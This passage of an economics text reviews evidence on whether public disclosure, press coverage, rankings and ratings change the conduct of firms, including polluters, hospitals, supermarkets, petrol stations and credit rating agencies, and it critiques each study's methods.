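Bui studied oil companies, about fifty of which reported in each year. On the first announcement day in 1989, their shares fell by an unexplained 0.7 percent, with a standard error of 0.3 percent, which would normally count as a real effect. But if the companies' returns had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the standard error would rise to about 0.7 percent and the fall would be indistinguishable from noise. When Bui treated the companies as a single portfolio, which accounts for this correlation, unusual returns appeared on four of fifty days around the announcements, two of them gains and two losses. Hamilton's sample covered many industries, whose shares probably move together less than those of oil companies, so Bui's result weakens Hamilton's finding but doesn't overturn it.

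A fall in the share price gives a firm a reason to pollute less, but doesn't show that it did. Campa (2018), in *Press and leaks*, examined pollution itself, using reports from 1996 to 2009. Newspapers were more likely to cover a plant's releases if their head office was nearby, and plants with more newspapers around them released less. When newspapers covered a plant that made consumer goods, its releases fell by 29 percent relative to those of plants they had not covered. The two groups had followed similar trends before the coverage.

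Neither pattern appeared in industries that sell mainly to other businesses. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, an earlier draft, contains a model that predicts this. Residents cannot see which technology a local plant uses, but they buy less from it if a newspaper reports that it is dirty. The plant chooses the clean technology when

chance of coverage × sales lost after coverage > extra cost of the clean technology.

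This is the earlier expected-cost expression with *q*, the chance that the audience acts, set to one. A maker of petrol or shampoo has household customers who might react to a bad story, but a maker of industrial solvents has few or none, so its *L*, the loss if the audience acts, is close to zero however many reporters live nearby. The model is plausible, but the evidence for it is based on which industries responded, not on sales. A consumer brand may also attract more attention from politicians and inspectors, which would produce the same pattern.

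For example, two Chevron oil refineries each released about a million pounds of toxic substances in 2003. The refinery in Contra Costa County, California, had several newspapers nearby, which published fifteen articles about its emissions between 2003 and 2008. The refinery in Jackson County, Mississippi, had only one newspaper within twenty miles and got no coverage. By 2009, releases had fallen by 50 percent at the California refinery and by 7 percent at the Mississippi refinery.

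Areas with many newspapers tend to be richer and better educated, and their residents may be quicker to complain. Campa therefore compared plants in the same industry, county and year, and adjusted for nearby residents' income, education and other characteristics. She also repeated the analysis with universities in place of newspapers, because plants near more universities should also have been cleaner if engaged citizens were the cause. They were not, Campa told Pacific Standard in *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*.

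According to the same interview, a plant five miles from four newspapers released about 9 percent less than one five miles from a single newspaper. Only 4 percent of the top twenty polluters in each state received any coverage of their figures, but rare coverage need not mean weak scrutiny, since plants may clean up to avoid being covered. The main weakness of this evidence is that plants report their own releases. The EPA audits some of them, but a plant that has just been in the news has a reason to recalculate its estimate as well as to cut its releases.

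### When the watchers disappear

If newspapers restrain firms, firms' conduct should get worse when a newspaper closes. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter tested this using 33 closures of American daily papers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities in 49 counties. They compared federal violations at these facilities in the three years before and after the closure with those at facilities elsewhere in the same state. Violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. Most of the violations concerned workplace safety, so the evidence extends well beyond pollution.

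The gap between the two percentages can be explained by how they were calculated. It need not mean that facilities committed violations that carried higher penalties, as Heese and colleagues infer. The average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, so in most years it had none and paid nothing, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Heese and colleagues handle this in a standard way, by adding one to each figure and taking logarithms. The resulting percentages depend on the units, and are much larger for dollars than for counts. Suppose that after a closure an extra 1.6 facilities in every hundred committed one violation a year and paid the typical penalty of about $15,000. Their method would then show a rise of 1.1 percent in violations and 15.4 percent in penalties, almost exactly what they found, even though the violations were no more serious than before. The actual increase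 in violations would be about a tenth, from the usual 16 per hundred facilities.

A weak local economy could explain both the newspaper closures and the violations, since struggling firms may cut corners, but several checks make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Violations rose mainly in counties with only one newspaper, and at facilities owned by large companies or companies that local newspapers often covered. A local recession should have affected less visible firms in the same county too. Violations also rose when the researchers used only closures they could attribute to the arrival of Craigslist, the website that took away newspapers' classified advertising income.

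The evidence on newspaper closures covers only violations that regulators detected. If reporters used to tip off inspectors, a closure would reduce the number of detected violations even as actual misconduct rose, and the true effect would be larger than the measured one. The evidence is also about newspapers in general, not mandated disclosure, and reporters can learn about a violation such as a blocked fire exit from an employee, without a filing.

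Financial analysts also stop covering companies for reasons unrelated to those companies. When two brokerages merge, they may have two analysts covering the same company and let one go. When a brokerage closes, its analysts stop covering every company on their list. *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?* (Chen, Harford and Lin, 2015) uses these events to study companies that lost an analyst. Chief executives' pay rose further above what the company's characteristics would predict, and managers were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value and to manipulate reported earnings. Investors also put a lower value on the cash a company held, as if they expected managers to waste more of it.

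Most of these effects appeared in companies that already had few analysts and faced little competition, just as newspaper closures mattered most in places with only one newspaper. Analysts therefore seem to restrain managers despite their conflicts of interest. The design is good because a merger between two brokerages is unlikely to change how managers behave at an unrelated company, other than by reducing analyst coverage. But all these forms of misconduct cost shareholders money, and analysts have much less reason to look for harm to other people.

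People who read no filings also expose misconduct. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became known between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of the cases exposed by someone outside management, and journalists and industry regulators revealed 13 percent each. Auditors revealed 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent, although both had a formal duty to look.

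They attribute the pattern to access and reward. Employees already know what is going on, and journalists can build careers on big stories. Employees came forward much more often in healthcare, where whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. The study cannot show that fear of exposure by journalists or employees prevents fraud, and it leaves out undiscovered frauds. But it suggests that *p*, the chance that somebody notices bad conduct, depends heavily on people with inside knowledge, whom a published document cannot replace.

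### Complaints that anyone could read

Some campaign groups have tried to raise *p* by making official figures easy for the public to search. In 1998 the American group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that combined the Toxics Release Inventory with information on health risks. Visitors could enter a postcode to see a ranked list of nearby polluters, and could send a complaint to a company through the site. Scorecard's effect on emissions is almost impossible to isolate because it launched nationwide at once, leaving no similar factories without it for comparison.

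The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-profit founded in 2006, built its Blue Map database from government records. The database grades companies by colour and shows them on a map, and it covers 16 million of them, according to the World Economic Forum's *IPE Blue Map Database*. In 2018 the institute and the NRDC, an American environmental group, launched a map that links international brands to the factories that supply them. Target, Gap and Puma were among the first to take part. Brands have more power over these factories than local residents do, so a factory that ignores residents may still respond to its biggest customer.

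The World Economic Forum credits brands' use of the data with motivating 31,000 companies to address violations and to measure and disclose information. This shows that companies responded, but some would have dealt with their violations anyway, and others may have explained violations to customers without ending them.

A field experiment in China provides much better evidence. More than 24,000 of the country's largest polluters have monitors on their chimneys and discharge pipes that send hourly readings to the local regulator, and the readings are public. Regulators already had the data they needed to catch violators, yet more than a third of the plants broke the standards in 2019. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned the plants to three groups and checked the readings daily from May to December 2020.

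- When a plant in the control group broke a standard, the researchers did nothing. About one plant in seven was in this group.
- For five plants in seven, a volunteer complained privately to the regulator, to the plant or to both.
- For the remaining seventh, a volunteer complained on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator's account so that anyone could see the complaint and the reply.

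Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60 percent relative to the control group, and private complaints by about 25 percent, although the wording was essentially the same. Sulphur dioxide concentrations in emissions from plants in the public group fell by 12.2 percent. It helped that the remedy was often cheap. Researchers who joined inspections found that nearly all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save on running costs.

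Buntaine and colleagues then tested whether publicity itself changed how regulators responded. They chose half of the Weibo complaints at random and paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to each, where a complaint would otherwise have received fewer than one. Regulators became 40 percent more likely to reply and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant. Local officials must weigh economic growth against the risk of unrest, and a protest over pollution can end a career. According to the researchers, public complaints appear to shift regulators' attention from growth towards avoiding unrest.

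Everything the volunteers told the regulators was already on the regulators' screens. The volunteers made it awkward for an official to go on ignoring a violation. In the expected-cost expression, this raised *q*, the chance that an audience acts, but barely changed *p*. The case for intermediaries usually rests instead on their finding or explaining information.

The experiment also tested whether scrutiny only shifts pollution to other plants, an objection that applies to almost every other study here. An inspector who visits one plant because of a complaint cannot visit another at the same time, so plants that escape inspection might pollute more. The researchers assigned 95 percent of plants to receive complaints in some cities and 70 percent in others. Plants in the control group did no worse where complaints were more common. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was 3.5 percent lower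 in the cities with more complaints, although that difference is only weakly significant.

This is the best available evidence that scrutiny changes conduct and not only paperwork, because a machine took the readings and the researchers found no sign of tampering. The result may not apply elsewhere, since the plants were breaking clear numerical limits, and the regulator could punish them and feared public unrest. If any of these three conditions were missing, the same social media post might achieve very little.

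### How much of the fall in pollution was ordinary regulation?

If scrutiny often works by prompting regulators to act, regulation might also account for most of the fall in American toxic releases. Bui tested this for oil refineries. Their total releases fell between 1987 and 1995 even though their output rose and they used more of the main toxic chemicals, so they had become cleaner rather than just shrinking or switching to unlisted substances.

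Many states added their own programmes to the federal inventory. Refineries in states that asked for extra reports or offered factories technical help were no cleaner than those in states that added nothing. Other states set numerical targets for reducing statewide toxic releases. Bui found that once a state adopted a target, its refineries released 10 to 14 pounds a year less per barrel of daily capacity, after adjusting for how dirty they had been at the start.

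Older air-pollution rules also mattered, although they cover common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide rather than the toxic substances in the inventory. Refineries that spent more on controlling common pollutants released fewer toxic substances into the air for their size. So did refineries in counties where the air failed national standards and the rules were stricter. Bui concludes that people have given disclosure too much credit and these older rules too little.

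The estimate for state targets needs some caution. The estimated reduction of 10 to 14 pounds per barrel of daily capacity exceeds the average refinery's total releases of 8.7 pounds. A reduction that large was possible because refineries in the states that set targets had started at 53 pounds, compared with 32 in the states that added nothing. The dirtiest plants usually have the cheapest improvements left to make, and adjusting for the starting level may not fully remove that advantage. States that set a target may also have been stricter in ways that Bui could not measure. Nobody collected these figures before 1987, so no one can check whether releases were already falling when reporting began.

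Disclosure may have helped to reduce pollution even if the refinery study's findings are right. Bui thinks the most likely way the inventory reduced releases was by prompting state and local governments to act. The study doesn't examine who persuaded them. If campaigners used the figures to demand a target, as other groups did with mortgage data, then both the campaigners and the figures contributed to the fall in pollution. Neighbours seem to have contributed less through the housing market, at least in Massachusetts, where Bui and a colleague found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices.

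Campa's results can also be reconciled with Bui's. Statewide targets and the stricter air rules, which usually apply to a whole county, can't explain why, of two plants in the same county and industry, the one with more newspapers nearby was cleaner. But Campa's 2012 draft estimates that without any local newspapers total toxic releases would have been only 3 percent higher, or 11 percent higher among plants that make final goods. Reported releases had fallen by more than 45 percent in six years, so newspapers may have had a real effect while accounting for very little of the decline.

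### An experiment that would settle more

Both randomised experiments concern companies that were breaking the law, which gave the regulator grounds to step in. The evidence on lawful but harmful conduct, such as most of the releases in the American inventory, comes from non-randomised studies. A campaign group could fill this gap cheaply by listing the 400 plants with the largest lawful releases, selecting half of them by lottery and publicising only those. Independent monitors would have to measure the result, and measurement would need to continue for several years, since a plant may cut its releases while reporters are interested and let them rise again afterwards.

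Governments are well placed to test whether firms improve mainly because they have to measure themselves. When a new disclosure law takes effect, a government could require every firm to start filing at the same time, but publish the figures of a randomly chosen group immediately and hold back the rest for two years. If both groups improved equally, publication would have added little, and the improvement would have come from measurement or from the regulator reading the filings. If the firms whose figures were published improved more, scrutiny by outsiders would explain the difference.

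In both experiments, researchers should also record inspections, sales and share prices to find out whether regulators, customers or investors acted on the publicity.

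## Who acts on a ranking: customers, managers or regulators?

Hospitals are a good place to test whether customers act on rankings, because hospitals record every patient and some rankings change every year. *U.S. News & World Report*, an American magazine, began ranking hospitals in 1990. From 1993 it combined a survey of doctors with statistics such as death rates, and listed the top 40 to 50 hospitals in each of up to 17 specialties. In *Reacting to rankings*, Pope (2009) tested whether hospitals gained patients when they rose in the list and lost patients when they fell.

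### Patients follow the rank and ignore the score

Pope counted patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, between 1994 and 2004. Medicare patients can choose among hospitals more freely than most privately insured patients, and a hospital can't attract them by cutting its prices, because Medicare fixes what it pays. Pope compared each hospital department with itself from year to year, so lasting differences in size or fame could not affect the result.

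A department that rose one place treated 0.9 percent more non-emergency patients in the first half of the following year. That was about one more patient for the average department, which treated 120 in six months. Departments moved by an average of 5.5 places a year, enough to change their non-emergency numbers by about 5 percent. Overtaking another hospital in the same state brought in nearly 7 percent more patients, though this usually meant rising several places in the national list.

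A hospital might rise because it had improved, and patients might have noticed the improvement for themselves. Pope therefore made three checks.

- **Emergency patients.** People in an ambulance rarely consult a magazine. Changes in rank had no detectable effect on their numbers, whereas a new wing or a growing local population would probably have brought in more patients of both kinds.
- **Timing.** The magazine's statistics were one to three years old when it published them. Patients who had spotted an improvement themselves should have arrived before the ranking caught up, but patient numbers followed the previous ranking much more closely than the next one.
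- **The score behind the rank.** The magazine also prints a percentage score for each hospital. In 1998 the University of California's San Francisco hospital fell from sixth to eighth for digestive disorders, behind its Los Angeles sister in seventh. The gap between their scores changed by the same amount between 2002 and 2003, but their ranks did not change. When Pope adjusted for the scores, a one-place rise still brought in about 1 percent more patients.

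The last check is the most convincing because it compares similar changes in measured quality that had different effects on rank. It also suggests that patients ignored the score, which is more informative than the rank. The survey of doctors explained over 95 percent of the variation in the score, while death rates explained less than 1 percent. Hospital ratings also often conflict, so patients who follow one list may not be moving to better care.

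Pope cannot tell whether patients chose the higher-ranked hospital or their doctors sent them there. In a survey he cites, only 12 percent of Americans thought newspaper or magazine ratings would greatly influence their choice of hospital. Hospitals may also have publicized the rankings, since more than 85 percent of hospital chief executives in another survey knew of them and had used them in advertising. If the sample is typical, the rankings moved over 15,000 Medicare patients and $750 million in revenue in about ten years.

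Evidence from New York is less clear. Since 1991, the state has published each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. According to Pope, one group of researchers found that the few hospitals marked as unusually bad lost patients, while those marked as unusually good gained none. Another group found no change in hospitals' shares of patients.

### Hospitals that the public could compare

A hospital's managers may respond to a bad result whether or not patients do. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care together, published a report on 24 local hospitals. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications in areas such as heart care and childbirth as better than expected, as expected or worse. The format made the best and worst hospitals obvious. The report went out with the Madison newspaper, and employers sent copies to their employees'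 homes.

In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) randomly assigned the state's 98 other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. Comparing the two groups tests whether managers will improve a hospital once they know its results, even if the public doesn't. Two years later the researchers checked the hospitals' results again and published them in *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005). The clearest differences were in maternity care, where many hospitals had scored badly.

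| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of maternity improvement activities, out of seven, after nine months | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Poor-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after birth | 7 of 8 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 11 |
| Poor-scoring hospitals that still scored poorly after two years | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

Seven of the eight poor scorers in the public report improved, whereas three would have at the other hospitals' rate. The first two rows rely on what hospitals told the researchers, but the last row uses state records of deaths and complications. Hospitals with a private report did somewhat more work on maternity care than those with no report, but their poor scorers were no more likely to improve.

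The advantage of publication is less certain than the table suggests. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for the hospitals' sizes and the varying precision of their scores, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both did better than the hospitals with no report. The public group improved more than the private group only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose results had worsened. Leaving it out would be justified only if something unrelated to the report went wrong there.

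The public report covered the hospitals in the Alliance's area, so the researchers did not choose them at random either. The three groups had similar results beforehand, but the Alliance had a history of pressing its hospitals to improve. It also set up a fund for improvement projects, two of which concerned childbirth, so some hospitals may have had extra money as well as bad publicity.

### Did managers fear losing patients or losing face?

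Managers in the public group expected the report to help or hurt their hospital's public image, depending on the hospital's score. Their expectations about market share did not depend on the score. The researchers then examined 2,234 hospital stays by people insured through the Alliance and found no shift towards the better hospitals or away from the worse ones.

That last result is weak evidence, because 2,234 stays over two years at 24 hospitals is only about 47 per hospital per year. A 5 percent change, like the one Pope found, would have been two or three patients a year at each hospital.

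The researchers' survey of local residents is more informative. Two years after publication, 14 percent had seen or heard of the report, and 10 percent of those, or about one resident in 70, had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. Switching hospitals was also unusually hard around Madison because it usually meant changing doctors. More than 85 percent of doctors there belonged to groups that each worked with a single hospital.

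Yet the report did affect what people thought of the hospitals. Before publication, 40 percent of residents could name a lower-rated hospital when asked which ones made more errors. Soon afterwards, 63 percent of people who had come across the report could do so, though this fell to 46 percent after two years. Nearly half of those who knew of the report had discussed it with someone else.

The hospitals therefore probably improved because managers feared for their reputation, with little or no pressure from departing patients. Hibbard and colleagues suggest the managers cared about the opinions of donors, future staff and allied groups of doctors. Donors were probably not the main reason, since the hospitals raised an average of only $250,000 a year. Employers are more likely to have mattered than the paper allows, because the Alliance negotiated contracts directly with every hospital in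 the report.

Professional pride probably mattered too, although managers who received a private report had the same reason to feel ashamed and did less. Perhaps pride depends on other hospitals seeing the score. State regulators had the underlying data on all three groups, so pressure from them can't explain the difference between the groups unless the publicity prompted them to act.

If hospitals were mainly afraid of losing patients, those with many rivals should perform better. *Effect of Market Competition on Hospital Performance for Heart Failure* (2011) found only small differences in performance between more and less competitive markets. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) found that, in eleven communities where employers had produced hospital report cards, some report cards prompted improvement while others had less effect because employers and hospitals fought over what to measure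 and whether to publish it.

### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Environmental ratings are meant for investors, who use them to choose "socially responsible" companies and avoid the rest. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied how ratings affect the companies themselves. They predicted that a poor rating would most affect companies that could improve cheaply or expected to gain most from improving. A poor rating raises *pqL*, so the cheapest improvements become worthwhile first.

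Chatterji and Toffel followed several hundred companies and used a rating agency's decision to extend its coverage, a change the companies had not chosen. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others did. The difference came mostly from companies that could improve cheaply and companies in heavily regulated industries.

The second group gives some evidence of whose reaction to a rating matters. Investors have no obvious reason to care more about a poor rating in a heavily regulated industry, unless they expect regulators to act on it. Managers there may have worried that a poor rating would attract inspectors, as the companies in Belnap's tax experiment seem to have feared the regulator. But companies in these industries also tend to have more environmental staff, who would know what to fix, so the pattern doesn't prove that managers acted out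 of fear of regulators.

Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley studied companies that KLD, a pioneer of ESG ratings, began to rate between 2001 and 2004. Those with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*. Good ratings may have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies KLD had rated favourably in the early 1990s later let their performance slip.

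Some of this convergence could be companies returning to their usual performance after an unusually good or bad year, so the best comparison for a poorly rated company is an unrated one with an equally bad record.

### How Israeli shoppers learned supermarket prices

Prices are easier to study than pollution or surgery because sellers can change them overnight and researchers can measure them exactly. In 2011 hundreds of thousands of Israelis protested against the high cost of living. Parliament responded with a law that required supermarket chains, from May 2015, to post online the price of every item in every shop and update it within an hour of any change. Some of the chains' chief executives warned that publishing prices would make collusion easier.

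Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, found that prices fell instead. They hired a survey firm to record the prices of 69 products in 61 shops during the year before the law took effect, and took later prices from a comparison site. They then compared the changes with those in four groups of prices that the law had not newly exposed:

- the same products on the chains' own shopping websites, where prices had always been visible;
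- 38 other products whose prices a consumer organisation was already publicising;
- products at a chain of drugstores, which was exempt from the law;
- products at small grocers, which were also exempt.

Newly public prices fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to the comparison prices, with consistent results across all four groups. The average household spent about a sixth of its disposable income on food, so it would have saved around 0.7 percent of that income if everything in its shopping basket had fallen by as much. Prices fell most at the more expensive chains and in shops with little local competition. Chains also began to charge the same price in every branch, which Ater and Rigbi attribute to fear of looking unfair once customers could compare branches.

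Few shoppers looked up the prices themselves. Three comparison sites were running by 2016, but none attracted much traffic. Newspapers and broadcasters used the free data to compare the prices of hundreds of products, whereas previously they had to send people to the shops. Discount chains then quoted the results in their advertisements. Shoppers have little reason to believe a supermarket that calls itself cheap, but a press survey makes the claim credible. The more expensive chains had no favourable survey to quote.

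Ater and Rigbi have changed their account of how this worked. In the abstract of an earlier version, *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (2018), they highlighted that prices fell as more people used comparison sites, whereas in later versions they emphasise advertising. Both could be true, since visits to the sites can grow and still be few, but the fall in prices is better established than the reason for it.

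Competition was also increasing before the law. Discount chains were gaining customers, and Mega, the second-largest chain, was in serious financial difficulty. The comparison with the chains' own websites helps separate the law's effect from these pressures, because a struggling chain would presumably cut its prices online as well as in its shops.

In this case, managers at both the cheap and the expensive chains seem to have acted on the ranking. The cheap chains advertised it to win customers, and the expensive ones cut prices, presumably to avoid losing them. Shoppers still mattered, but most of them probably learned which chains were cheap from the press or an advertisement.

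### How a petrol price website raised margins in Chile

In 2012, Chile began requiring petrol stations to report their prices to a public website within fifteen minutes of changing them at the pump. The site started with the region around Santiago in March and covered the whole country by July. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2019) used these staggered dates to compare stations in six large cities, setting those whose prices were already online against those whose prices were not yet.

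Margins rose by about 9 percent, or 6.5 pesos a litre. Luco defined the margin as the pump price minus tax and wholesale cost. This includes distribution costs, so he adjusted for changes in them. The design has one weakness, which is that the cities in the data joined on only four dates, all within five months, so there are few independent comparisons however many stations each city has. Luco used statistical methods designed for this problem and still found a rise.

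Petrol stations' margins changed by very different amounts across neighbourhoods. Luco had data on where drivers were when they looked up petrol prices on a phone app. Margins rose least, and in places fell, where drivers looked up prices most often. These areas were also richer, so a policy meant to help consumers probably cost poorer drivers the most.

### When buyers compare and when sellers watch

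Petrol stations can keep prices high without any agreement, as long as each expects its rivals to match a price cut. Suppose a station that undercuts its neighbours earns an extra *G* a day until they notice, which takes *T* days. They then cut their prices too, and the station loses a total of *C* compared with having kept its price high. Undercutting pays only if

*G* × *T* > *C*.

Suppose a station that undercuts its rivals earns an extra $200 a day until they notice, but later loses $1,000. If rivals take a week to notice, the station gains $1,400 before the loss, so it cuts its price. If a website lets rivals notice within two days, the station gains only $400 and keeps its price high. But if enough drivers use the site, a price cut brings in many more customers. If that raises the extra profit to $600 a day, the station gains $1,200 in two days, which again exceeds the later loss, so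 it cuts its price.

Luco's own model is more complete because it discounts future profits and varies the cost of a price war with the number of informed drivers. It also implies that faster monitoring by rivals raises the price that stations can sustain, and that a larger share of informed drivers lowers it. So if sellers start using a website before buyers do, prices will rise at first and may fall later.

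The expected-cost expression omits this effect because it includes only the penalty for bad conduct. Rivals also use the published information, and in this case it lets them punish a station sooner for doing what lawmakers wanted.

Other petrol markets fit the same account. Luco cites a study by Federico Rossi and Pradeep Chintagunta of Italian motorways, where margins fell by 20 percent on average after signs went up showing the prices at nearby stations. Every passing driver could read them without visiting a website. In Perth, Australia, stations had to announce the next day's prices. Another study Luco cites found that the stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate as an effective cartel, so an evaluation in the second year would have missed the harm.

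The number of buyers who know which sellers are cheap, however they found out, is a better measure than website traffic. Few Israeli shoppers used the comparison sites, so if traffic were all that mattered, Israeli prices should have risen too. They did not, and press surveys and advertisements reached people who never visited a comparison site.

Other differences between the two countries probably mattered too. A supermarket chain would have to coordinate thousands of prices with its rivals, whereas a petrol station would have to coordinate only a few. Israeli managers also had reason to fear the competition authority, because in 2013 a court sentenced the chief executive of the largest chain to two months in jail for breaking the authority's conditions on a merger. Comparing only two countries can't show how much each difference mattered, so the variation between Chilean neighbourhoods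 is better evidence for the role of informed buyers. It is still not conclusive, because Luco did not control where drivers searched, and richer neighbourhoods may have differed in other ways.

### How to tell the audiences apart

Each case points to a different audience, and in each a fairly simple test could rule out the main alternative.

| Case | Audience the evidence favours | Main alternative or doubt | What would settle it |
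|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. News hospital rankings | Patients | Doctors who refer them | Ask new patients who chose the hospital, and why |
| Wisconsin hospital report | Managers worried about reputation | The employers who bought the care | Randomly choose which hospitals in one area to name |
| Environmental ratings | Managers wary of regulators | Investors, or staff who knew what to fix | Track inspections and share sales after a poor rating |
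| Israeli supermarkets | Rival chains, and shoppers who heard from the press or advertisements | Competition that was already increasing | Start the law at different times in different regions |
| Chilean petrol stations | Rival stations, and drivers where many compared prices | Other differences between rich and poor areas | Advertise the website in randomly chosen towns |

Advertising to drivers in some Chilean towns but not others would be a cheap test, and it would address the weakest part of Luco's evidence. If margins fell only in the towns with advertising, informed drivers would have to be the reason.

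A government can also find out who lacks information before it legislates. Germany's cartel office investigated the petrol market first and, according to ProMarket, concluded that competition was weak because buyers could not see prices well enough. If stations already know one another's prices, as that diagnosis suggests, publishing them informs buyers more than sellers.

For hospitals and polluters, a rating agency could test several audiences in one experiment. It would take a few hundred organisations about to receive a poor rating and randomly decide who else would see it: nobody, the largest customers, the regulator or the general public. It would have to tell each organisation's managers who would see the rating, because managers may act on what they fear before anyone responds. Before the results came in, the researchers would ask the managers whose reaction worried them most. They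 would also measure the organisations' conduct independently.

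## What happens when the rated firm pays the rater

Unlike a hospital ranked by a magazine, a company that borrows by selling bonds usually chooses the agency that grades them and pays for the grade. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, because the borrower issues the bonds. It solves the problem of funding an agency whose ratings anyone can copy, since the agency doesn't depend on readers for income. But it also gives the agency a reason to please the company it is judging.

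### From thick manuals to a fee from the borrower

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, for American railroads, and sold them to investors in manuals. Poor's, Standard and Fitch had followed by 1924, and Poor's and Standard merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's (S&P). The grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower in default, and each step is called a notch. At first no law required anyone to use the ratings, but Hilt, Frydman and Bernstein, in *Effects of the Introduction of Securities Ratings in the Early Twentieth Century*, found that they had a substantial effect on bond markets.

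Regulators then wrote ratings into their rules. White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, describes how a 1936 rule stopped American banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, which today means anything below BBB−. State regulators later tied the capital that insurers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted a similar rule for brokers in 1975, it worried that a bogus agency might promise AAA to anyone who paid and a terrible grade to anyone who didn't. It therefore accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and immediately gave that status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It admitted only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three.

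Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Nobody has established exactly why, but White lists several possible reasons. Photocopiers were spreading, so the agencies may have feared that one investor would buy a manual and copy it for friends. The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, and borrowers may have become willing to pay for proof that they were safer, although the bankruptcy should have made investors willing to pay more too. The agencies may also have belatedly realised that borrowers needed a rating to sell bonds to banks and insurers.

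### Selling a regulatory licence

Frank Partnoy built a broader argument on the last of these reasons in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He began with the paradox that since the mid-1970s the agencies had prospered and ratings had become more important, even though ratings had become less informative and several large borrowers had defaulted without the agencies foreseeing it. One would expect an ordinary information business to lose customers in these circumstances.

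Partnoy argued that the agencies had moved from selling information to selling "regulatory licenses". A borrower will pay for a good rating because of what it legally allows the bond's buyer to do, even if the buyer learns nothing new from it.

White's figures show how valuable such a licence could be. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that held $100 million of mortgages needed $4 million of capital against them. If it instead held the same amount in mortgage-backed securities rated AA or better, it needed only $1.6 million. The bank saved $2.4 million of capital whether or not the rating was right. Its bond manager might even share the seller's preference for an inflated rating, because a bond that investors know is riskier than its grade pays more interest than others with that grade.

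Some people inside the industry agreed. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, warned regulators that their use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in the rating business.

The argument is hard to test. The agencies point out that bonds with lower ratings have consistently defaulted more often. White replies that an agency could achieve the same record by copying the bond market, where investors already demand more interest from borrowers they distrust. Bond prices also move when an agency changes a rating, which may be because the agency revealed new information or because banks and insurers are selling bonds that have become more costly or illegal for them to hold.

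Partnoy wanted regulators to replace the ratings in their rules with credit spreads, the extra interest a bond pays over a safe government bond. Spreads react faster than ratings, but they also jump during a panic, so a rule based on them could force many banks to sell at once.

### How a borrower can inflate honest ratings

Ratings can be too high even when every agency is honest. In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp analysed ratings shopping, in which a borrower asks several agencies for an opinion and publishes or buys only the most favourable. Each agency may be right on average, but the borrower will tend to pick the rating that errs most in its favour.

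Suppose two agencies rate the same bond with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, measured in notches. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The error in the higher rating is

max(*e*₁, *e*₂) = ½(*e*₁ + *e*₂) + ½|*e*₁ − *e*₂|.

The first part averages zero. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average inflation is therefore

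½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

If σ is one notch, the published rating will be 0.56 notches too high on average. With three agencies the average rises to 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85 notches. Requiring borrowers to publish two ratings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A borrower who asks three agencies and drops the lowest rating will publish two that average 0.42 notches too high. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the borrower had asked, but they can't tell from a single published AA whether it was the only rating the borrower received or the best of three.

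Complex products make ratings shopping worse because they increase σ. Two agencies reading an ordinary company's accounts will mostly agree. If σ is 0.2 notches, picking the higher of two ratings gains the borrower about 0.11 notches, which is hardly worth a second fee. A security made from thousands of mortgages is much harder to judge because its safety depends on how many households will default at the same time. If σ is two notches, the gain is 1.13 notches, and the borrower has a strong reason to seek a second rating. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why an upward bias appeared only after assets became more complex, even though borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

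The calculation assumes that the agencies' errors are independent. If the errors have correlation ρ, the inflation from choosing the higher of two ratings falls to σ√((1 − ρ)/π), which is only 0.18 notches when σ is one notch and ρ is 0.9. So shopping can't explain an error that every agency makes, such as being too optimistic about house prices.

### What payment did to ratings of ordinary bonds

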